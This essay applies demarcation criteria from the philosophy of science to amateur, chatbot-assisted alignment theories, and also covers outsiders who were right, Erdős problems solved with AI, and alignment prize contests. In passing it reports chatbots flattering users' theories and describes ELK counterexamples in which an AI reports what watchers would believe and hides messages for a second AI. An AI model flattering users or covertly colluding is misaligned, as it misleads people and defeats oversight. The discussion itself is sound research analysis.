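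The best-known proposal is Karl Popper's. In *Science* (1957), he traced it to Vienna in 1919, when his friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because their theories seemed to explain everything. He came to see this as a weakness. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. Adler's followers could say that feelings of inferiority drove the first man to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars close to the Sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, the theory would have been in serious trouble.

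Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, and that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions. Probability theory gives one reason to value risky predictions. If a theory makes an event nearly certain, and the event would have had probability q if the theory were false, observing the event multiplies the odds that the theory is true by about 1/q. If q is 5%, one success raises a theory's chance of being true from 1% to about 17%. If q is 100%, the event would have happened even if the theory were false, so observing it adds no support. Popper wouldn't have argued this way, since he hoped to do without inductive reasoning altogether.

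The coherence theory fails Popper's test, because its author can explain candour by high coherence and lying by low coherence. The argument about superintelligent machines does little better, because a defender can dismiss any well-behaved model as not intelligent enough yet. Reward hacking is easier to test once someone makes a specific claim about it. For example, Sharma and colleagues could have refuted the claim that people who rate chatbots' answers favour agreement, by finding that they don't.

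Popper also warned against rescuing a refuted theory with an assumption made up for the purpose. A chatbot can supply such an assumption in seconds, for example that coherence counts only at "sufficient recursive depth". However, scientists sometimes rescue theories for good reasons. Pigliucci points out in *The Demarcation Problem* that astronomers kept Newton's mechanics when it seemed to give the wrong orbit for Uranus, and this soon led to the discovery of Neptune. Other astronomers could check the assumption of an unseen planet with a telescope.

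Bad theories can also pass the test. The Princeton historian Gordin (2017) notes that believers in Bigfoot and people who deny that HIV causes AIDS make precise, falsifiable predictions. The coherence theory could be made falsifiable too. Its author could define R as the share of replies consistent with earlier ones and D as the number of topic changes, then predict that models with high C will lie less on a standard test. A chatbot could make that revision in minutes, and the theory would then pass without anyone having more reason to believe it.

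In 1919, Karl Popper wanted to distinguish science from pseudoscience, not to determine when a theory is true or acceptable. He thought that science often errs and that pseudoscience may stumble on the truth.

### What people do when a theory fails

Thomas Kuhn (1970), in *Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?*, disputed Popper's use of astrology, his favourite example of pseudoscience. Astrologers made many predictions that failed, and they admitted it. Their excuses were reasonable, since few people knew exactly when they were born and the tables of planetary positions contained errors. Doctors and weather forecasters still explain failures in much the same way.

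In Kuhn's view, astrologers had no puzzles to solve. An astronomer whose prediction failed could re-examine old observations, take new measurements or adjust the theory, and colleagues would agree on what counted as a solution. An astrologer's forecast could fail for so many reasons that the astrologer couldn't tell from the failure what to change. Kuhn argued that in ordinary research, scientists take the current theory for granted and blame a failed solution on the scientist who proposed it.

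Reward hacking produces puzzles of this kind. Once researchers knew that raters favoured agreement, Shapira and colleagues could work out when training should amplify agreement and then examine actual reward models. The coherence theorist has no similar puzzle to work on when a chatbot lies. But Kuhn's test also excludes the argument about superintelligent machines. Kuhn associated debates over fundamentals with philosophy and much of social science, and thought a field became a science when its members largely gave up such debates to solve puzzles. The Alignment Forum called the field pre-paradigmatic, so by this standard much accepted alignment theory isn't yet science.

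In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a 1973 radio talk for the Open University, Imre Lakatos put more weight on a theory's history. He assessed research programmes, in which scientists keep a core idea and revise the assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if the revisions lead to the discovery of new facts, and degenerating if they only accommodate known ones. The prediction of Neptune was progressive. The "recursive depth" assumption would be degenerating unless it led to a discovery.

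Lakatos thought critics should be lenient with young programmes, so the criterion is less useful for screening a first submission than a third or fourth version. A moderator can then check whether the coherence theory predicts anything the first version didn't, or whether its author has only added answers to objections. The argument about superintelligent machines has at least led to research with new findings. Reward hacking suggests that chatbots trained on people's ratings will flatter them, though someone might have expected that without any theory.

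Thagard (1978), in *Why Astrology is a Pseudoscience*, also judges a theory by how its supporters behave. He calls a theory pseudoscientific if it has long made less progress than its rivals and left many problems unsolved, and its supporters make little effort to solve them, ignore comparisons with other theories and choose their evidence selectively. Unscientific origins don't make a theory pseudoscientific, as McGill University explains, since chemistry grew out of alchemy. McGill also describes a matching test in which astrologers averaged one correct answer each. Their federation responded that astrology "may not always give quantifiable results but it works nonetheless".

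A four-month-old theory can't meet the first condition, so Thagard's criterion wouldn't class it as pseudoscience. It also has no community of supporters, but a moderator can still examine the author's conduct by asking how many conversations the author left out in which the chatbot became less candid, and why. Forty favourable conversations would be very weak evidence for the theory if there were 400 in total.

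### Whether any criterion can work

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Larry Laudan (1983) argued that philosophers should stop looking for a criterion that separates science from non-science. To sort every case, such a criterion has to state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Meeting conditions that are only necessary doesn't show that physics is a science, and failing conditions that are only sufficient doesn't show that astrology isn't one.

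Laudan thought that no proposed criterion came close to separating science from other activities. Aristotle required certainty and knowledge of causes. Medieval scholars therefore didn't count mathematical astronomy as a science, since astronomers only fitted models to the positions of the planets. Other philosophers required that scientific claims be well tested, but carpenters have better evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint than cosmologists have for some of their assumptions. Progress doesn't distinguish science either, because literary critics and military strategists have made some, while certain sciences have gone decades without any. Laudan concluded that the activities people call science probably share no distinctive standard of evidence.

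Laudan also noted that philosophers tended to use these criteria to attack views they opposed, as Popper did with those of Marx and Freud. Laudan proposed dropping the word "pseudo-science" and asking directly what evidence supports a claim. A moderator can do this without settling what science is. The evidence for the coherence theory, for example, is 40 transcripts that its author selected.

Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry edited a volume of replies in 2013 that included a chapter by Sven Ove Hansson. The volume revived work on demarcation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. In his own chapter, Pigliucci accepts that nobody has found necessary and sufficient conditions for science but argues that the distinction can be useful without them. A boundary can be blurred and still separate the clear cases, and a theory can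 be more or less scientific.

The reasons for calling something a pseudoscience may also vary from case to case. Creationists who believe that the Earth is a few thousand years old make a testable claim, and geologists have refuted it. Pigliucci faults the creationists' replies, such as that the laws of physics have changed or that God made the world look old. Laudan objected that Popper's measure of testability can compare two theories only if one logically implies the other. Pigliucci replies that scientists now compare rival theories with Bayesian methods and other statistical tools. That is a good answer for theories that assign probabilities to data, but the coherence theory doesn't assign any.

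If no single feature is decisive, a moderator might look for several together. *Paul Thagard’s Demarcation Criteria* reports that Thagard moved toward this approach ten years later, listing features that pseudosciences usually have, such as a lack of simplicity and unity. Experienced reviewers work more like this, but nobody has established how much each feature should count in alignment. A chatbot can also add several reassuring features at once, including equations, a section on limitations and a comparison with rival theories.

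One of Laudan's footnotes mentions a more promising test for conceptual work. The philosopher William Bartley had argued that whether people can criticise a theory matters more than whether they can test it. Someone who rejects the argument about superintelligent machines can deny that intelligence would confer that much power, or that the makers would fail to notice the wrong goal in time, so both sides know what they disagree about. A critic of the coherence theory has no clear claim to dispute, because R and D could mean almost anything.

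Laudan doubted that openness to revision shows whether a belief is well founded, and he was right, because a theory can be clear and still wrong. But Bartley's test, unlike Popper's, excludes vague arguments without also excluding philosophical ones, and a moderator can often apply it by looking for definitions of the main terms.

### Who draws the line

Sociologists have studied how scientists exclude people. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) uses the term "boundary work" for the way scientists describe science to the public so that the description includes them and excludes their rivals. One example comes from early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where George Combe promoted phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal mental faculties.

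Combe claimed that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton tested this and found it larger in women. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, and relied on how a skull felt to the phrenologist. Hamilton dismissed it as "a comparison of two hypothetical quantities", an objection that applies equally well to C = R/D.

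Hamilton also challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that most experts had already shown their contempt for it and so couldn't judge it fairly. He told audiences to observe nature for themselves and compared himself with Galileo, Harvey and Newton. ChatGPT reassured Allan Brooks with a similar list that included Leonardo da Vinci.

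The anatomists won. Edinburgh University refused Combe a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science didn't let him form a phrenological section. Gieryn points out that the anatomists had professional reasons to want this, because phrenologists threatened their authority and the way the university divided up its subjects. Physiological psychologists later adopted some ideas from phrenology's founder but didn't accept Combe as one of them.

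The anatomists were right that phrenology evaded tests, even though rejecting it served their own interests. Similarly, an overworked moderator who wants a shorter queue may still be right to reject a theory. Gieryn's account is more useful as a reason to check whether moderators hold insiders to the same standard. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was empirical when contrasting it with religion and theoretical when contrasting it with engineering. A moderator who rejects the coherence theory for having no experiments, then promotes an established researcher's theory that has none either, applies standards just as flexibly. It would be fairer to reject the coherence theory for its undefined terms.

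The sociologist Robert Merton gave a more flattering account of scientists' conduct, based on four norms that Gieryn lists: communism (sharing findings), universalism (judging claims without regard to who makes them), disinterestedness and organised scepticism. These norms don't separate the examples well, since the coherence theorist may share every transcript, expect no money and welcome comments. Universalism constrains the people who screen submissions more, since it rules out rejecting a theory because its author is an amateur.

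### How people on the fringe work

Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, looked for differences in behaviour that would help officials decide whom to take seriously. Their study of fringe physics included 17 interviews and visits to three conferences. They found that many contributors were retired and many were engineers, but used neither as a criterion. Like Pigliucci, they expected the boundaries to be fuzzy.

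Collins and colleagues describe mainstream scientists as balancing individual originality against the authority of shared methods and results, which Kuhn called the essential tension. They use "pathological individualism" for originality without that restraint. The Natural Philosophy Alliance, a group of dissident physicists, accepted no authority except logic and data. If everyone took that literally, nobody could rely on anyone else's measurements and research would stop. The group's members attended the same conferences but promoted incompatible theories. One participant said newcomers "all come away believing they're the new Einstein".

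Other features of the fringe include:

- **Opposition as the main purpose.** Members organise around rejecting an established theory such as relativity.
- **Revolutionary intent.** They want to replace as much as possible, whereas Einstein and Max Planck tried to preserve what they could.
- **An expired sell-by date.** Mainstream researchers have lost interest in a claim after a long period without success, even if nobody has conclusively refuted it.
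- **An oblique orientation.** Authors write mainly for the public, as astrologers do, and don't try to persuade scientists.

These features can distinguish fields that otherwise look similar. University parapsychologists run careful experiments and publish in peer-reviewed journals, and Collins and colleagues distinguish them from the mainstream only by their field's expired sell-by date. Research on the foundations of quantum theory counts as mainstream, although arXiv has moved many of its authors into a general category or excluded them.

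The coherence theorist shows both revolutionary intent and pathological individualism. The individualism may be more extreme than among the physicists, who had to listen to one another, because the theorist can talk to a chatbot that has no rival theory of its own.

But the same criterion, applied strictly, would exclude some of alignment's founding work. Collins and colleagues treat individual blogs as pathologically individualistic because nobody assesses the posts before publication, and the Yudkowsky posts from which LessWrong grew weren't peer reviewed either. Revolutionary intent is also a weaker sign in a young field with little settled theory to preserve. A better sign is whether authors answer critics, use other people's results and change their minds after posting. That evidence takes time to appear, and an author whose first post never gets past a filter has little chance to provide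 it.

The comparison comes out roughly as follows:

| Question | Coherence theory | Argument about superintelligent machines | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could an observation refute it? (Popper) | No | Hardly, with present systems | Yes, for specific claims |
| Do failures create solvable puzzles? (Kuhn) | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Do revisions lead to new facts? (Lakatos) | Too early to tell | Indirectly | To some extent |
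| Do supporters compare rivals and count failures? (Thagard) | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Can critics say exactly what they reject? (Bartley) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do its authors work with critics and colleagues? (Collins and colleagues) | No | Yes, though less so at first | Yes |

Popper's and Kuhn's tests put the coherence theory in the same group as the argument about superintelligent machines. Bartley's test separates it from both accepted ideas as soon as it arrives. The table's entries are judgments about three examples, and someone who thinks less of the accepted work would fill it in differently.

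### A reality check for authors

The forum user eggsyntax offers something more practical, a check that authors can carry out before they submit. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, it has three steps:

1. Ask a fresh model for a critical review. The suggested prompt also asks whether the project is science, art or something else, and tells the model to keep several hypotheses in mind and give each a probability.
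2. State a specific, testable, quantitative hypothesis and design an experiment that could refute it. Preregister the prediction and the analysis, which means recording them publicly in advance, then run the experiment. Pure mathematics is exempt.
3. Write the shortest and simplest account possible, with links to the review, the preregistration and the data, and one sentence on why the result matters.

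The first step is the weakest, since a model's favourable review is poor evidence. One commenter tried the prompt on a deliberately crank-like essay claiming that ageing extends lifespan, and Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly. The second step would help the coherence theorist more. To make a quantitative prediction, the theorist would have to define R and D, and might discover that the chatbot had never given them a fixed meaning. Preregistration would also prevent the theorist from choosing 40 favourable transcripts afterwards.

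Another user, Charlie Steiner, raised the most substantial objection. Steiner thought the second step misrepresented science, because scientists also do observational studies, build instruments and fit curves to data without starting from a hypothesis. They can contribute a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the existing one, or propose an experiment for others to run. Steiner considered public preregistration good but not required, and worried that authors would see the steps as an unrealistic standard set up to win an argument.

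Steiner would rather ask whether the author knows the current state of the field and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other researchers. Someone who claims to advance particle physics should know the standard model and its mathematics. People who don't know the field make well-known mistakes and can't connect their work to anyone else's.

For example, if the coherence theory's author knew the research on sycophancy, they would see a rival explanation for the 40 transcripts: the chatbot had inferred that its user valued candour and produced answers that appeared candid. No general rule about hypotheses would have suggested this explanation. The author could then look for evidence that distinguishes it from the coherence theory.

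An author's knowledge of the field is harder to check in alignment than in physics, though, because alignment has no established theory comparable to the standard model. A chatbot can also write a convincing literature review for an author who has read none of the papers. A short conversation with an expert would reveal this, but it would take up some of the expert's time.

eggsyntax agreed with most of the objection and defended the step on practical grounds. The guide had to be short enough for people to read. If it admitted that science doesn't always need a falsifiable hypothesis, readers whom a chatbot had fooled would assume that theirs was one of the exceptions. Many of the texts eggsyntax had seen contained much more basic errors, such as adding a number of seconds to a level of "meaningness".

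This is a sensible defence of the steps as advice to authors, but it doesn't justify using them as a rule for rejecting papers. The argument about superintelligent machines would fail the second step, as would much of the theory that Alignment Forum users said they wanted to read. Steiner also accepted that the steps are a good way to get sceptics' attention, because they let readers assess an unlikely claim with little effort.

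### Science, truth and an expert's hour

Several commenters thought the reality check left out importance. One gave the example of a theory that there are 20 people in a classroom. It may be new, anyone can test it by counting, and it could well be true, but it is worthless to science. Another commenter, who reviews conference papers, often sees results that are correct but uninteresting. eggsyntax thought importance was too subjective for a short guide meant to help people notice invalid work.

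A moderator who calls a theory "bad" may mean that it is unscientific, that it is false, or that it is not worth an expert's time. *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* similarly argues that demarcation covers several distinct questions and that no single criterion suits them all.

Whether a theory is testable, whether it is true and whether it deserves experts' time are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. The classroom theory is testable and perhaps true, but no expert should spend an hour on it. A theory that geologists have refuted can be scientific by Popper's standard and still be false. The argument about superintelligent machines fails Popper's test, and nobody knows whether its conclusion is true, yet it deserves experts' time because so much depends on the answer. The revised coherence theory, with R and D defined, would be testable and probably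 false, but it might be worth an hour if a cheap experiment could settle the matter.

Moderators mainly have to decide whether a theory is worth an hour of reading. Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists why they had ignored a published paper that challenged the basis of their work. The physicists cited its style, the unfamiliar journal and author, the author's thin record and the paper's resemblance to other attacks on relativity. These are reasonable grounds for reading something else first, but none of them shows that the paper is wrong.

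Gradowski describes a paradox in which scientists have to discount fringe theories to protect established knowledge, but should also value them as a possible source of new ideas. Keeping the three questions apart reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. A forum can decline to spend an hour on a theory without declaring it false or unscientific, and can tell the author what would change the decision. For the coherence theorist, that might be definitions of R and D, one prediction and an answer to the sycophancy explanation. The author then knows what to work on, though a correct theory may still go unread if its author can't meet those requests.

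## When outsiders were right, and what gatekeeping costs

A list of outsiders who turned out to be right, like the one ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks, is no evidence for a new theory, because it leaves out everyone who was just as confident and wrong. The successes can still show what helps a correct outsider get taken seriously. Studies of contests and journals also give some idea of how often outsiders succeed and how often gatekeepers reject good work.

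### Outsiders who solved known problems

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, was sure that only astronomy could provide one. The practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, as Jeppesen and Lakhani recount in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2009). Parliament had fixed the required accuracy in advance, so the board could test a clock on a voyage regardless of its opinion of clockmakers.

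Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras with no degree when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. His letter listed theorems, mostly without proofs. Hardy already knew some of them and could test others. Some of Ramanujan's claims turned out to be wrong, but the correct ones impressed Hardy so much that he soon arranged for Ramanujan to come to Cambridge.

A puzzle from 1950 asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Mathematicians had long known the answer was at least four. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey, who is known for his work on ageing, constructed a network of 1,581 points that can't be coloured with four, so the answer is at least five. Others could check the network by computer.

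David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, found a 13-sided tile in 2022 that seemed to cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat. Specialists had been looking for such a tile for decades. Smith wrote to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist who studies tilings, and they proved the result in 2023 with two other researchers.

Harrison, de Grey and Smith worked on problems that specialists already wanted to solve, and Ramanujan found a reader who could judge his formulas. All four produced work that others could check. Ramanujan and Smith also needed a specialist's help to turn their findings into accepted mathematics.

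Outsiders can also be wrong about famous problems whose answers can be checked, such as how to trisect an angle with a straightedge and compass. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only these tools works for every angle. Trisecting 60°, for example, would require constructing the length x = cos 20°, which satisfies 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. A straightedge and compass can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by arithmetic and repeated square roots, and no solution of this equation has that form. Amateurs have kept proposing constructions anyway, some of them very good approximations.

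Mathematicians can safely reject a new compass-and-straightedge method for trisecting any angle without reading it, because Wantzel's theorem proves that no such method exists. Alignment moderators have no theorem that rules out grand frameworks in general, so whenever they reject one unread, they risk rejecting one that is right.

### Amateurs, chatbots and Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open questions, which are now collected on a public website. They have become popular with amateurs who use chatbots. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported in February that AI tools had helped to solve around 100 of them, at first mainly by finding existing solutions to similar problems.

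The clearest success by an amateur came in April, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro Erdős problem 1196 in a single prompt, without knowing its history. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Erdős scored each set by summing 1/(a log a) over its members a. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford proved in a 2022 doctoral thesis that the prime numbers have the highest score, about 1.64. Erdős also guessed that the highest possible score falls towards 1 for sets that contain only very large numbers. Lichtman had tried to prove this but got stuck.

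Terence Tao thinks everyone who had worked on the problem made "a slight wrong turn at move one". ChatGPT instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had applied to this kind of question. Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who realised it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman described the raw proof as quite poor, and an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao have since shortened it.

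A forum that automatically rejects AI prose from newcomers would probably have rejected Price's text. It reached experts because he had a friend who could recognise its value. Most people who develop a theory with a chatbot have no such friend. Price also worked on a precise question that mathematicians already agreed was worth answering, so he did not have to persuade anyone that a solution would matter.

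Barreto had been involved in an earlier success with problem 728, which asks how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Without further restrictions, the question has trivial answers, such as a = b = n, which makes the two products identical. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof that an AI system called Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro, and two days later he had a stronger version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how people on the website's forum established what the two AI systems had achieved.

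| Question about the result | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | A computer checked the formal proof |
| Is this the problem Erdős meant? | Forum members judged the first version only a partial result, and Barreto had the systems prove the version they agreed on |
| Did a person supply the mathematical idea? | Barreto clarified that no one had, and Tao vouched for this |
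| Had someone solved it before? | A forum member searched the literature and found no earlier solution |
| Could the result be stronger? | Tao pointed out that the same argument proves more |

The literature search matters because a correct proof may not be new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, another apparent AI success, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also says that the January 2026 results are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit, and describes Problem 728 as a minor problem solved with known methods.

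Amateurs may not have this opportunity for long. The most important results on Erdős's problems now come from AI companies, which can use models they haven't released. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. OpenAI announced solutions to three more of his problems on 1 August.

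### What a proof checker can settle

The computer checks in these cases use Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a program can verify each step. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that wrote Lean versions of proofs for four Erdős problems. The proof for Price's problem took 3,988 lines. *LeanMarathon* argues that when AI has discovered a proof, this kind of check guarantees its correctness better than prose does.

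Some authors now have their proofs checked in Lean on their own initiative. *Unit fractions with semiprime denominators* (2026) presents a proof of problem 306 whose author used AI at every stage, from exploring strategies to drafting the text. The author had the proof written in Lean "precisely because the development was AI-assisted". The paper discloses that the check assumes one result Lean has not verified, an inequality due to Ramanujan.

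Lean is especially useful to outsiders. It checks a proof the same way whatever the author's degree or writing style, and persuasive prose can't get a false step accepted. Experts don't have to spend a week looking for an error in a stranger's proof. They still have to read the theorem statement, since a system can prove something slightly different from what people wanted, as happened with Barreto's first version.

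In conceptual alignment, most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions, which Lean takes as given. The coherence theory's author could define R and D as numbers, assume that a system never deceives its user when C is above 1, and have a chatbot prove that a system whose R is twice its D never deceives its user. Lean would accept the proof, but it would be worthless as a guide to real AI systems because it assumes the link between C and deception and gives no way to measure R or D.

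A proof checker could verify some of alignment's mathematical results, such as the formula by Shapira and colleagues for how training amplifies sycophancy. But it could confirm only that the formula follows from their idealised version of training, not that companies' actual training resembles that version.

### Scientists outside their own field

To estimate how often outsiders succeed, researchers need a record of everyone who tried. Jeppesen and Lakhani had one from InnoCentive, a company that publishes research problems from firms' laboratories and offers cash prizes for solutions. The firms' own scientists had failed to solve many of the problems. Anyone could register, and the firms judged solutions without knowing who sent them.

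The data cover 166 problems and up to 80,000 registered people. Of the 14,659 who opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution. The firms, which had often worked on these problems for years without solving them, awarded prizes to 75 submissions from 59 people. Those submissions solved 49 of the problems, or about 30%. But each problem attracted an average of 9.9 submissions, so only about one submission in 22 won.

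Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete responses. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point raised the chance of winning by 3.3%. Women were also 23.4% more likely to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani see both results as evidence that people on the margins look at problems differently. They also suggest that women may submit only when they are very sure of a solution, which would explain the second result without any difference in perspective.

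The effect of distance is small and somewhat fragile. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The respondents rated the distance themselves, and only 39 of them had won. Firms that had already tried the obvious approaches may also have been more interested in unusual ones.

More importantly, most of these outsiders were trained scientists. About 65% of respondents had a doctorate and 19% had another advanced degree. A physicist who solves a chemistry problem is an outsider to chemistry but knows how to run an experiment and recognise a failed one. Winners also worked about 112 hours on average, compared with 33 for the others. The study is good evidence for letting scientists from other fields submit work, but it provides little evidence about people with no scientific training.

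Jeppesen and Lakhani say this kind of open search needs clear criteria for a solution. A firm can test whether a submitted enzyme stays stable at high pH, but an alignment researcher usually has no such test for a new theory of machine values.

### Alignment's own contests

Alignment has welcomed self-taught people since Yudkowsky, and several contests have offered prize money for ideas. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* reports 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in the successive rounds, with 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners, for a total of 17 awards from 99 entries. The organisers named a lack of prestige and the demands on their time as the main obstacles.

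One forum user observed that, as far as they could see, every winner either worked on alignment full time or was funded to focus on it. A winner disagreed, saying they had developed their idea in their spare time while researching molecule design and finishing coursework. So at least one part-time contributor won, though that person was not new to research.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a larger contest in January and February 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In ARC's main example, an AI watches over a diamond through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but training on human judgments could teach it to say whatever a person watching the screen would believe.

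The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a prize contest with unusually explicit rules. Entrants proposed a way to train an AI system to answer honestly, and ARC looked for a situation in which the method would fail. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal won at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample already on ARC's list. A sufficiently promising proposal that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000. People could send in a rough outline, and ARC would try to tell them whether it might qualify.

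*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, and that eight of those people shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. According to *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, about one for every six proposals, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the $50,000 prize.

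Many entrants had the same ideas. ARC's list names 16 people or teams who won with versions of one strategy, which was to reward the system for answers that a second AI finds useful. The simplest counterexample is that the first system could hide information for the second in its choice of words while telling people something false. ARC gave prizes to proposals that forced it to find a harder counterexample, and only honourable mentions to those that the simplest one defeated.

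The number and quality of the submissions surprised ARC. Several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before, though most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC acknowledged that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. It had these problems even though it had written the question and published a list of tests, whereas a moderator who receives an unsolicited grand framework has no set question or tests to judge it against.

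The contest is reasonable evidence that newcomers can learn to do useful conceptual alignment work. One person who was ineligible for a prize estimated spending 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would otherwise have won $15,000. This person didn't expect the ideas to lead to substantive progress and valued the exercise mainly as a way to understand the problem.

ARC's contest is much weaker evidence about amateurs. ARC published the winners' names but not their backgrounds, and the names include established researchers such as Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. The contest also took place before ChatGPT appeared, when entrants had to understand a long technical report before they could write a plausible proposal, which probably kept many people out. If the contest were run today under the same rules, a larger share of the proposals would probably come from people who couldn't explain them.

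### Good work that gatekeepers rejected

Professional journals' mistakes are better documented than those of forums. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which other journals later published 757, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that eventually received the most citations, and editors rejected 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

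This result is less damning than it sounds, because the journals rejected nearly everything. If they had picked their 62 papers by lottery from the 819 that were eventually published somewhere, the chance of rejecting all 14 of the most cited would have been about (757/819)¹⁴, or 33%. The result is what one might expect if editors had no ability to recognise the very best papers, so it doesn't show that they were biased against them.

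Editors judged ordinary papers much better. Manuscripts they rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and low reviewer scores also predicted fewer citations. Siler and colleagues conclude that gatekeepers usually make sound decisions but may have trouble recognising unconventional or outstanding work. This is a concern for alignment because one very good idea from an outsider could be worth more than many competent papers.

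*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found a more reassuring record at another journal, the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. Articles the journal published averaged 34.4 citations, compared with 13.7 for manuscripts it rejected that other journals later published. More than half of the rejected manuscripts appeared in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. Only 38% of those received more citations than the articles the first journal published in the same year.

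*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* explains why citations are an imperfect measure of these decisions. Authors may use reviewers' comments to improve a rejected paper, so the version that later does well may not be the one the editor saw. Papers in prominent journals also attract citations because of where they appear, which makes the journals' choices look better than they were.

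An editor can also have a good reason to reject an excellent paper. In *Moderating principles* (2022), a moderator of arXiv's section on computing and language recalls rejecting "some excellent papers" in linguistics because they contained no real computer science. Linguists have other places to publish, but a conceptual theory of alignment may be too speculative for computer science and too technical for philosophy. Several moderators could each reject it for a sound reason and leave the author with nowhere to publish.

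arXiv's subject categories began as a service to readers. Paul Ginsparg expected about 100 papers in the first year, 1991, but more than 1,200 had arrived by the following summer, according to Nautilus. He divided them into categories and recruited volunteers to look after these. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, describes how arXiv later came to rely on software to sort and filter thousands of papers a month with very little human work. Reyes-Galindo credits this with much of arXiv's success but finds significant harm to authors whom the system keeps out of the main categories, and argues that its boundaries need continued checks.

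The harm from a false rejection depends partly on how soon someone else has the same idea. Sothanaphan reports that within a week of Barreto's announcement, the mathematician Carl Pomerance realised that his own earlier work could be extended to give a similar result. If the forum had ignored Barreto, mathematics would have lost little. Much the same is true of an ELK proposal that 15 other people also submitted. Ignoring Price would have done more harm, because specialists had been making the same mistake for years.

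Rejection also harms an outsider more than a professional. Other journals accepted four out of five of the rejected medical manuscripts, so their authors mainly lost time. An amateur whom LessWrong rejects may not know where else to go, or may give up. They may also take the theory back to a chatbot, which could tell them that the rejection proves the theory is important.

### The outsiders nobody counted

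Almost everything people know about outsiders suffers from survivorship bias, because the successes left records and the failures mostly didn't. Hardy kept Ramanujan's letter because its author was a genius. Nobody knows how many other unknown clerks wrote to Cambridge mathematicians and had their letters thrown away, or how many of those letters contained anything of value.

The wave of chatbot attempts on Erdős problems began only in late 2025, but it suffers from the same bias. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody knows how many problems people tried. Price found his proof while giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT as an occasional pastime, and the failed attempts got no news coverage.

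To measure a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI models $300 per problem. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Bloom had selected the problems for their interest and difficulty, so the rate for a typical open problem would be higher, and newer models may already do better. Even so, the results are much less encouraging than a list of announcements would suggest.

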